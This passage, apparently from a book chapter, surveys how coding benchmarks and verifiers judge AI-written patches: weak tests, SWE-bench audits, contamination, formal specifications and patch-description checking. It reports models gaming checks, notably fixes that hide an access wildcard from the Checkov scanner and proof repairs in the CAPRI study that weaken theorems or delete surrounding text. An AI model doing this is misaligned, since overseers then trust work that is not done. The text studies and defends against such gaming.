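PatchDiff writes new tests for each patch it examines. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve the benchmark by adding tests that every later patch would have to pass. UTBoost gives GPT-4o the issue, the code and the existing tests, and the model chooses where to add new tests and writes them. UTBoost then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

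One of the weak tests belonged to Seaborn, another charting library. Seaborn can fit a curve through a set of points, and the fix was meant to make this work with missing data. The developers' test deleted the *x* and *y* values of the same points. An agent's patch removed the missing *x* values and the missing *y* values separately, which passed that test because both lists ended up the same length. UTBoost's test deleted a single *x* value but not its *y* value, so the patch produced lists of different lengths and the program stopped with an error.

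UTBoost found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong. This percentage applies only to tasks whose tests were already known to be weak, so it can't be compared with PatchDiff's 11%.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the harness. When a Django test printed its name on one line and its result on the next, the harness could mistake the test's description for its name. Correcting this and similar problems turned more supposed passes into failures. With the new tests and the repaired harness, they identified 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. Some of the wrong verdicts came from the harness rather than from weak tests, as had happened with GenProg's faulty scripts a decade earlier.

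Two of the same researchers later helped to build SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much more aggressive system that works in two stages. The first stage looks for code that the existing tests don't reach. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases. It then rereads its tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS finds the nearby lines that supply values to the changed lines or use values from them, checks which of these the tests ran, and asks GPT-5 for tests that run the rest.

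A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so in the second stage GPT-5 deliberately writes subtly wrong patches that pass the developers' tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a new test to catch it. Some of the patches turn out to behave exactly like the reference patch. If the tests reject one of those, they are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

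One of these deliberately wrong patches was for Astropy, an astronomy library that reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. According to the issue, Astropy should ignore capitalization when reading this format. The wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the developers' tests because they contained only the first two spellings.

Real agents make similar mistakes. Django can start PostgreSQL's command-line program for a developer, and it has to give that program the database password. One issue was a request to pass the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program can give to another. The reference patch first converts the password to text, in case somebody has entered it as a number. The developers' test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed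 when SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password.

It's debatable whether all 25 patches deserved to fail. Someone with a numeric password in their settings would get an error. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers, and a maintainer might reasonably say that passwords should be in quotation marks.

Other rejections are easier to defend. Django's admin pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. According to an issue, the button should have depended on permission to add records, but it depended on permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions, so it still hid the button from people who could add records but not change them, which was the original problem.

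Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones and were wrong by that measure. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Most of the improvement came from GPT-5's first batch of tests, which rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The search for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. SWE-ABS probably did so much better than UTBoost because its model was stronger and could see the reference patch.

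Showing a model the reference patch can also mislead it, because the model can treat an incidental detail of the developers' code as a requirement. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The developers' fix happened to cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, and the new tests required that limit even though the issue did not concern length.

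Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for those 53 tasks before they calculated the 19.8%. If they leave the 53 tasks out, SWE-ABS rejects 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15.2%. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with an unfair new test. Nobody measured the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they were sorting the patches by type of mistake, so they assumed that each patch contained one.

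Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Yu and colleagues also presented results for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. SWE-ABS rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of the 150 tasks (65%), compared with 50% for SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gap arises because they sampled only from tasks that at least one agent had passed.

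### Fixes that silence a scanner

A patch can also satisfy other kinds of automatic check without fixing the fault. Terraform sets up cloud servers, databases and access permissions from text files, and a scanner called Checkov reports risky settings in those files. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave models a Terraform file along with one of Checkov's findings and asked for a minimal repair. Of the 96 repairs Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced, 80 made the finding disappear.

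The researchers then used Terraform to work out what each repaired file would set up, without setting it up, and compared this plan with the one for the original file. They could compare plans for only 37 of the repairs, mostly because many of the files depended on components missing from the test environment. People then judged those 37. In 23 cases, the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and the model had fixed every one. The other 14 files came from real projects, and in ten of these the fault was still there even though the scanner no longer reported it.

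Nine of those ten repairs involved the same Checkov rule. The rule flags access policies that apply to "\*", which means every resource in the account. The model rearranged the policy so that the asterisk was somewhere Checkov didn't inspect. Checkov stopped flagging the policy, but it still gave access to everything.

Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", but a model doesn't need to intend deception to produce one. The model was prompted to address the scanner's finding, and it did. A patch can remove the symptom without fixing the fault, as can also happen when a patch is tested with a crash reproducer.

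The 14 cases are too few and too unusual to give a general rate, especially when nine of the ten involve a single rule. The researchers also supplied some of the missing components so that another 31 repairs of real files could reach the same stage, and people found no deceptive fixes among those. GPT-4o left the fault in place in nine of its 14 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight, so the problem isn't specific to Gemini, but all three models are now old.

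### Correct fixes that the tests reject

Developers who write tests for a pull request only need their own fix to pass, so their tests can depend on names or details that nobody else would think of. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this problem. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

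The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for features the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, shows the first kind of flaw. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's code, and the issue was a request for those diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and their tests import that function by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name fails before the tests start. SWE-bench's creators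 tried to filter out tasks like this, but this one got through both their filter and OpenAI's 2024 review.

The second kind of flaw can arise when a pull request fixes several issues at once. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function solves certain equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The task description says that the function misses zero when zero is a solution. But the developers' pull request also dealt with two other issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

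The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, because the reviewers didn't look at the other 362 tasks. But the figure for the whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4%, since a task that a strong model keeps failing is more likely than most to have unfair tests. The audit also wasn't a good way to find tests that are too lenient, because agents tend to pass those, so they would rarely have been in the sample.

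After this audit OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first went through the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
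- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That figure includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, so not all of the broken tasks reject correct patches. Lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

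In one of the broken tasks, the program must write the entries of a table of contents as text. The description gives the exact format, with examples that have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests expect two. An agent that follows the instructions will therefore fail, while one that adds a second space by mistake could pass.

By the time of the audit, the best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks remained after the engineers ruled out those they considered broken. Even a model that passed all 482 would have needed to pass at least 105 of the broken ones to reach that score. Lenient tests probably account for some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed what the tests required or already known it.

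### Models that remember the fix

OpenAI began to suspect that models had learned some of the answers in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with that name around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned in training.

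Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data includes its tasks or solutions. To look for more examples, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference patch for each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they remembered. Since GPT-5 knew the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the developers' fix or specific parts of the description for at least some tasks.

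Gemini's example was Grosse's username bug. The prompt gave only the task's reference number and asked for the description and the fix. Gemini described the bug correctly and reproduced the developers' change to both validators, including the exact pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. Grosse had suggested `\A` instead of `^`, so Gemini must have learned something about the finished fix as well as the issue.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training. Unfair tests make that advantage larger. In the Pylint task, for example, even a model that solves the problem will almost certainly fail the tests unless it remembers the name `get_annotation`.

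Wu and colleagues still recommend treating contamination and weak tests as separate problems, because they need different remedies. Even a bug that developers fixed yesterday may have very poor tests, and even excellent tests can't distinguish a fix that a model worked out from one it remembered. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because it seemed less contaminated. The same kind of probing found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI still later found faults in the benchmark's tests.

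### What stricter tests cost

A patch that fails stricter tests may still be correct, depending on where the tests get their expected results. PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all rely on the reference patch, which can include arbitrary choices by its developers.

Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on 257 patches for Java programs that people had labelled correct. Researchers ran each patched program and the developers' version on automatically generated inputs, and the two behaved differently for 16 of the patches. On closer inspection, ten of those patches were wrong, despite their labels. The other six were false alarms, some caused by invalid inputs or by imperfections in the developers' own fixes. A benchmark that automatically rejected all 16 patches would have wrongly rejected more than a third of them.

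Researchers usually judge the tests that agents write by running them on the buggy program, where they should fail, and on the developers' fix, where they should pass. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, asked whether those tests can also judge patches written by others. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. According to the benchmarks' official tests, 27,749 were correct and 54,830 were wrong. They had coding agents write tests for each task and ran those tests on every patch.

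| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests let more wrong patches through but accepted about three-quarters of the correct ones. The percentages are averages across tasks, and a test run that gave no usable result counted against the model in both columns.

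In the earlier invented example of 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, a project would keep about 30 correct patches and at most five wrong ones with GPT-5.6-sol's rates. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates, it would keep about 46 correct and at most ten wrong. A team that has many candidate patches for the same bug and needs only one might prefer the stricter tests. But if each patch is the only one for its bug, the stricter tests would reject 16 more correct fixes to avoid about six wrong ones.

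Strict filtering can't help if none of the candidates is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a tool called Opad that checks whether patches cause crashes or memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches in one collection, but when its developers built it into a repair system, the system correctly fixed only one more bug than before.

The last column of the table counts a task as right only if the tests failed on the buggy program, passed on the reference patch, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. GPT-5.6-sol's tests met the first two conditions in 59.3% of tasks but all four in only 9.2%, which shows how little a successful run on the reference patch guarantees. Tests that fell short may still have been useful, because a single mistake among an average of 133 patches per task was enough to fail. Lu and colleagues had also made the set of tasks harder by removing those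 whose bugs most agents could reproduce easily.

Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because the labels "correct" and "wrong" come from the kind of developer-written tests that OpenAI found many faults in. Lu and colleagues used a model and a manual review to remove tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to the reference patch, but they can't have caught them all.

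One example concerns Caddy, a program that runs websites. Its `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses it should use, and a bug stopped Caddy from starting if the list contained more than one. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy version and passed on the developers' fix. Unlike the official tests, this test didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that counted as wrong. It also required Caddy to report an error if the list was empty, which the official tests didn't require, so it rejected a patch that counted as correct.

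The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or what should happen if there are none. More tests wouldn't settle either question, because someone would first have to decide what Caddy should do.

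## Formal specifications and proofs

Anyone writing a formal specification for Caddy would have to settle both questions, because the specification would have to cover lists in any order and empty lists. A program called a verifier could then try to prove that a patch meets the specification for every permitted list of addresses, including lists that nobody thought to test. But the proof would cover only the behaviour in the specification. Models now write specifications as well as patches, and they sometimes leave out part of the required behaviour or copy the bug.

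### Contracts and loop invariants

A specification for a single function usually takes the form of a contract. The precondition is what must be true of the inputs when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must then be true of the result. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a paper on evaluating specifications, uses a definition that goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the 1960s. A function *C* meets a contract with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q* if, for every input *x*,

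*P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*)).

If an input breaks the precondition, the contract places no limits on what the function does with it.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of binary search, a quick way to find a number in a sorted list. The function checks the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. Its precondition is that the list is in ascending order. Its postcondition is that the function returns a position that holds the number, or −1 if the number isn't in the list.

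The function works in a loop, and a verifier can't follow the loop round by round because the list could be any length. The programmer therefore adds a loop invariant, which is a condition that is true before the first round and still true after each one. In binary search, `low` and `high` mark the two ends of the part still to search. The invariant is that the number isn't anywhere before `low`, or anywhere from `high` onwards. The verifier has to prove three things:

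1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point `low` and `high` enclose the whole list, so nothing lies outside them.
2. Each round keeps it true. If the middle item is too small, so is everything before it, because the list is in order. The function can safely move `low` past the middle item. The same argument in reverse covers a middle item that is too large.
3. When the loop ends without finding the number, the invariant implies the postcondition. By then `low` and `high` have met, so the discarded parts make up the whole list. The number isn't there, and −1 is the right answer.

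The second step depends on the precondition that the list is in order. If it weren't, the number could still be before the middle, and the proof would fail. The verifier also has to prove that the loop eventually stops, which follows because the part left to search shrinks in every round.

### How a verifier proves a contract

Faria and colleagues wrote their binary search in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. Dafny turns the code, the contract and the invariants into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. For each condition, Z3 looks for values that would make it false. For the second step above, it would look for a list in ascending order in which the middle item is too small but the right number comes before it. Z3 proves the condition by establishing that no such list exists. Dafny accepts the function when Z3 has proved all the conditions.

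Dafny does all this without running the function. A test might search the list 1, 4, 4, 6 for 3 and check that the result is −1. Passing that test shows that this one search works, whereas the proof covers every number and every list in ascending order, however long.

A verifier can also reject correct code, because the solver may run out of time or miss a step that a person would find obvious. Programmers get round this by adding hints, such as extra assertions, and 56% of the 110 programs that Faria and colleagues studied needed some. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that although a successful proof is reliable, a failed one may mean only that the proof was too hard to find.

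Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example from a programming contest. The task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and gains a ring of cells at each step. A correct program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that followed the wording of the task, adding 4(*n* − 1) cells at step *n*. The formula and the specification always give the same answer, but the verifier couldn't prove this automatically, so it rejected the program. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted the program at once because it only had to prove that the program computes its own formula.

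### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose that a sorting function leaves some lists out of order, and a team asks a coding agent to fix it. The team's contract requires the result to be in order, and the agent submits this function in Dafny:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Here `s` is the list to sort and `r` is the result. The line beginning with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires that no item in the result be larger than any item after it. The agent's function ignores `s` and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items to be out of order, so the postcondition is true for every input and Dafny accepts the fix. An ordinary test that sorted 3, 1, 3 and expected 1, 3, 3 would have caught the mistake.

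The team forgot to require that the result contain the same items as the input. They can add that in one line:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset is a collection in which the order of the items doesn't matter but the number of copies does. For the input 3, 1, 3, the multiset contains one 1 and two 3s, while the agent's result is empty. Dafny now has to prove that the input and the result have equal multisets for every input, and it rejects the fix because they don't. If the contract required only the same distinct values, the function could return 1, 3 and lose one of the 3s. With both conditions, each input list has exactly one acceptable result.

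Yang and colleagues needed a similar condition for a harder problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The task is to sort only the items at every third position in a list. Their postcondition requires the result to have the same items as the input, the items at other positions to stay where they are, and the items at every third position to be in ascending order. Without the last condition, a function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy the postcondition.

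### What a proof takes for granted

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so someone still has to check that the specification is right. Sometimes there is hardly any specification to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) recreated an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, and ran it on HumanEval with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved a few things about them, such as that they always finish, but not that their answers were right. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues object to evaluations that report only how many programs the verifier accepted, though they don't blame the system for the missing postconditions.

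Vempaty and colleagues' own system makes a model write a specification first, and rejects any proof whose postcondition doesn't refer to it. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully proved programs (11.5%) failed the hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. One possible cause is that the specification is too weak. They give the example of a function that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet it. They didn't work out how many of the failures had this cause, and some may have come from the translation from Dafny to Rust or from faulty tests.

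A proof also depends on a simplified model of everything around the function. If the function calls a library that nobody has verified, someone has to write an axiom, a statement about the library that the verifier accepts without proof. If the axiom is false, the proof may be worthless. Whole numbers in Dafny also have no upper limit, so a proof about them may not hold for the same function in a language that limits their size.

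The verifier, its solver and the computer they run on also have to work correctly, and every check has to be left on. Dafny has an `assume` statement that makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. Faria and colleagues had to tell their models not to use it, not to disable the check that loops finish, and not to remove test assertions. They still recommend that people inspect the results.

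### How well models write specifications

Most programmers have never written a contract or a loop invariant, and learning how takes time. Faria and colleagues gave short verification exercises to seven master's students who had been learning Dafny for six weeks. The students completed 42% of the exercises by hand and 86% with a language-model assistant.

In their main experiment, published in January 2026, Faria and colleagues gave models 110 Dafny programs averaging about 23 lines. The programs had comments and tests, but the models had to supply the contracts and invariants. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both worked on each program and could revise their answers after seeing Dafny's error messages. Dafny accepted a solution for 108 of the programs (98.2%) within eight attempts. Without the error messages, the two models together solved only 57.3% in five attempts.

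The tests were meant to expose bad specifications. Dafny tried to prove each test assertion from the function's contract alone, without running the tests or using the function's code. A contract therefore passes only if it is strong enough to guarantee the expected results. One of the programs searches a list for a value and returns a position where it occurs, or −1 if there is none. In one attempt, Claude's contract described what must be true if the result is −1 and what must be true if it is zero or more, but didn't rule out results like −2. Dafny proved that the function met this contract, but couldn't prove the test assertions, because a function that always returned −2 would have met the contract too.

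A contract can also be too strong. In another attempt at the same program, Claude's contract required the *first* position where the value occurs, although the comment allowed any. The code happened to return the first one, so Dafny accepted the contract. Faria and colleagues caught this with a negative test, an assertion that Dafny should be unable to prove. In the list 3, 2, 1, 3, the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and the comment allows either. If Dafny can prove that the result is 0, the contract is too strict.

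The researchers compared the models' final contracts with ones that experts had written, and 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that were too weak. Claude corrected all four after negative tests exposed the errors. These are very good results, but the programs were small exercises whose code was already correct.

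Yang and colleagues' results, published in August 2026, look much worse. They asked six models to write specifications for the HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant whose users usually have to write proofs step by step. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted the right output for every input in a large test set, and couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 28.05% of the problems. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so for 1.22%.

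Much of the difficulty lay in the proofs. When Yang and colleagues put their own carefully reviewed specifications through the first half of the check, the same prover succeeded on only 30.5% of the problems. Gemini's specifications did almost as well, so its 28% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many were right. Many specifications also failed before any proof was attempted, because Rocq couldn't compile 22% of Gemini's and 92% of DeepSeek's.

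Both studies gave the models correct code, but someone checking a bug fix doesn't know whether the code is correct. Wang and colleagues recreated that situation with 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had written for programming contests. A model received the task and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A verifier called Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

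| Model that wrote the specifications | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong programs whose specification matched the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 24.6% |

Frama-C accepted few of the wrong programs, but it also rejected most of the correct ones, from about 75% with GPT-5.5's specifications to 85% with GPT-5.4-mini's. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than half of the programs it accepted were wrong, partly because the collection contained more wrong programs than correct ones. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the task, and many of the others were rejected because of an error in the specification itself. Wang and colleagues classified the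 specifications automatically by running test cases. They couldn't classify a third of GPT-5.5's, so its true share of matching specifications may be higher.

Across the three models, Frama-C accepted a wrong program 185 times. In 74 cases, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the models might do better with them on. A more elaborate procedure that let GPT-5.5 revise its specifications raised the number of correct programs accepted from 126 to 166.

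### Proof repairs that change the theorem

Projects that rely on proofs have to maintain them, because changing a definition can break a proof that used to work. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to fix 12 broken proofs from their own projects, which use the proof assistant Isabelle, without changing anything else. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of 180 runs. In six of those 144, the model had changed text it was not allowed to change.

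In one of the six, the model added the statement it had to prove to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, the model deleted text surrounding the proof. Isabelle correctly accepted all six files because their proofs were valid. But Isabelle checks only the file it receives, so a developer who looked only at its result would have thought that the model had proved the original theorem.

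Woodcock and colleagues therefore added an edit contract, which restricts the patch rather than what a function returns. The developer marks the part of the file the model may change. A separate program compares the original and repaired projects byte by byte and rejects any difference outside that part. It also rejects commands such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without proof. This check caught all six violations. It would also reject a harmless extra space elsewhere in the file, but Woodcock and colleagues prefer a strict rule that is easy to audit.

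As a simpler precaution, they also tried showing the model only the broken proof and Isabelle's error message, and accepting only a new proof in return. The model then produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations, compared with 31 valid repairs and three violations when it could edit the whole file. A team that uses contracts to check an agent's code should probably protect the contracts in the same way, since an agent that can edit a postcondition can weaken it to make a bad patch pass.

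### Checking a patch against its description

Few projects have formal specifications, but most pull requests include a written explanation of what the change is for. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that uses this explanation to look for unintended changes. Testora has a model write tests for the changed code, then runs them on the old and new versions. If the results differ, a model decides whether the explanation accounts for the difference.

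One pull request to SciPy, a scientific library for Python, made a function that calculates entropy accept more kinds of array. For the same list of numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. Accepting more kinds of array shouldn't change the answer, so Testora reported a problem. It found 19 such bugs in hundreds of pull requests to four Python projects. But only 58% of the differences its model classified as unintended really were, and the model identified only 60% of the unintended ones.

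Testora can't detect a bug that leaves the old and new versions behaving alike, as when a patch fails to fix part of the problem. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, deal with this by turning the description into assertions that a computer can check. PatchGuru works as follows:

1. A model reads the pull request, any linked issues and the code around the changed function. It then writes assertions about what should change and what should stay the same, along with inputs to try.
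2. PatchGuru puts the old and new versions of the function into one program, runs both on those inputs and checks the assertions.
3. If every assertion holds, the model makes the assertions more general and adds unusual inputs.
4. If an assertion fails on the new version, a model reviews the failure and decides whether the patch or the assertion is wrong. PatchGuru warns the developers only if the model blames the patch.

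Marshmallow, a Python library that checks and converts data, used to reject local file addresses, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. A developer wrote a patch to allow them. PatchGuru first wrote assertions that both versions accept ordinary web addresses, both reject invalid ones, and only the new version accepts file addresses. It then tried an address that began with `FILE` in capitals, which the new version rejected. Testora missed this bug because the old version had rejected the address too.

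Le-Cong and colleagues ran both tools on 400 merged pull requests from four Python projects. Pradel, who worked on both tools, ran Testora for them. PatchGuru raised 39 warnings, of which 24 were right, and Testora raised 22, of which seven were right, so each tool raised 15 false alarms. Only two of the problems appeared on both lists. In seven of PatchGuru's 24 cases, the code was fine but the description was inaccurate. The other 17 were bugs, and 12 of those were still in the latest version of the software, unnoticed. The developers confirmed all 12 and have fixed 11.

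The developers' tests and reviews had missed these problems. To compare PatchGuru with those tests more directly, Le-Cong and colleagues deliberately introduced small errors into the patched functions. PatchGuru's assertions caught 70% of the errors and the developers' tests caught 58%. Together they caught 81%, so each caught some errors that the other missed.

Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, such as ones that other parts of the program would never pass to the function. The model's review of each failure prevented many more false alarms. When Le-Cong and colleagues turned this review off, PatchGuru raised 195 warnings, and they estimate that only about 25 were right.

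PatchGuru handles only patches that change a single Python function, and it couldn't produce working assertions for 64 of the 400 pull requests. It also relies on an accurate pull request description. If a coding agent misunderstands an issue and then writes both the patch and the description, PatchGuru may check the patch against the agent's misunderstanding, although a linked issue could reveal the original request.

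### Proofs for bugs in real projects

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms because it measured a simplified version of the outline. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point of the outline and to have a point touching each side, which rules out boxes that are too small or too large.

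Nobody could realistically verify all of Matplotlib, so the proof covers only the changed code and uses an axiom to describe each unchanged function that this code calls. In the histogram task, the axiom is that when simplification is off, the function supplying the points returns all of them in order. Ma and colleagues tested their axioms on random inputs and on inputs that models had chosen to break them. They also required each specification to reject the original, buggy code.

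The projects are in Python, but the proofs are about separate versions of the code that a verifier can handle. For the histogram task, this is a short program in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. No proof connects that program to the patch in Matplotlib. The link between the proofs and the running software depends on testing and review by models. Ma and colleagues compared each verified program, or a Python translation of it, with the real function on at least 100,000 inputs, and had models look for discrepancies.

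They then used the 500 tasks to test whether specifications help an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 tried every task with different kinds of help, and they used three verifiers for the kinds that involved one.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
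| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct specification helped the agent a lot, but one it wrote itself didn't. Three model reviewers audited the agent's specifications, and on average only 56% passed. Those that failed usually covered only some of the behaviour the issue required. Specifications failed the audit more often when the accompanying patch failed (92%) than when it succeeded (51%).

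The English specification did slightly better on the tests than the formal ones, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing exactly what the fix should do rather than from the proof. The specifications may also have given the agent information that the issues lacked. Ma and colleagues could see the reference patches and hidden tests when they wrote the specifications, and they adjusted them by considering whether a program could meet the specification and still fail those tests. OpenAI had found that some of the tests check for behavior not described in the issues, and the specifications may include it.

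Ma and colleagues argue that formal specifications have another advantage. With a formal specification, nearly all the patches that passed the tests also passed verification, but with the English specification, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0% under a stricter audit. However, the audit looked for any input on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, while verification checked only the behaviour in the specification.

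The same audit failed many patches that the agent had written without help. Of the 425 patches that had passed the tests, 134 (31.5%) behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input, which lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues treat all 134 as flawed, which may be too strict. In PatchDiff's results, some patches that differed from the developers' fix were correct, and many others were hard to judge.

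The method builds its specification from a known correct patch, so it can help audit a benchmark but can't yet check a fix for an open issue. Ma and colleagues also applied it to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are much larger. It succeeded with all three verifiers on 242 tasks and failed with all three on 22 of the other 24. Most of the patches in those 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, which changes nothing that a precondition or postcondition can describe.

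## Screen recordings and screenshots as evidence of a fix

Few projects have a formal specification of how a menu should open or where the cursor should go after a key press. Someone reviewing a fix for a bug in such behavior usually wants to see the program working. Reviewers used to build the patched program and try it themselves, or rely on a screenshot from the author. Coding agents can now run the program, click through the changed feature and attach a video to the pull request. The video is easy to follow, but it shows only one session, and the agent that wrote the patch usually decides what to do in it.

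### How agents film their own work

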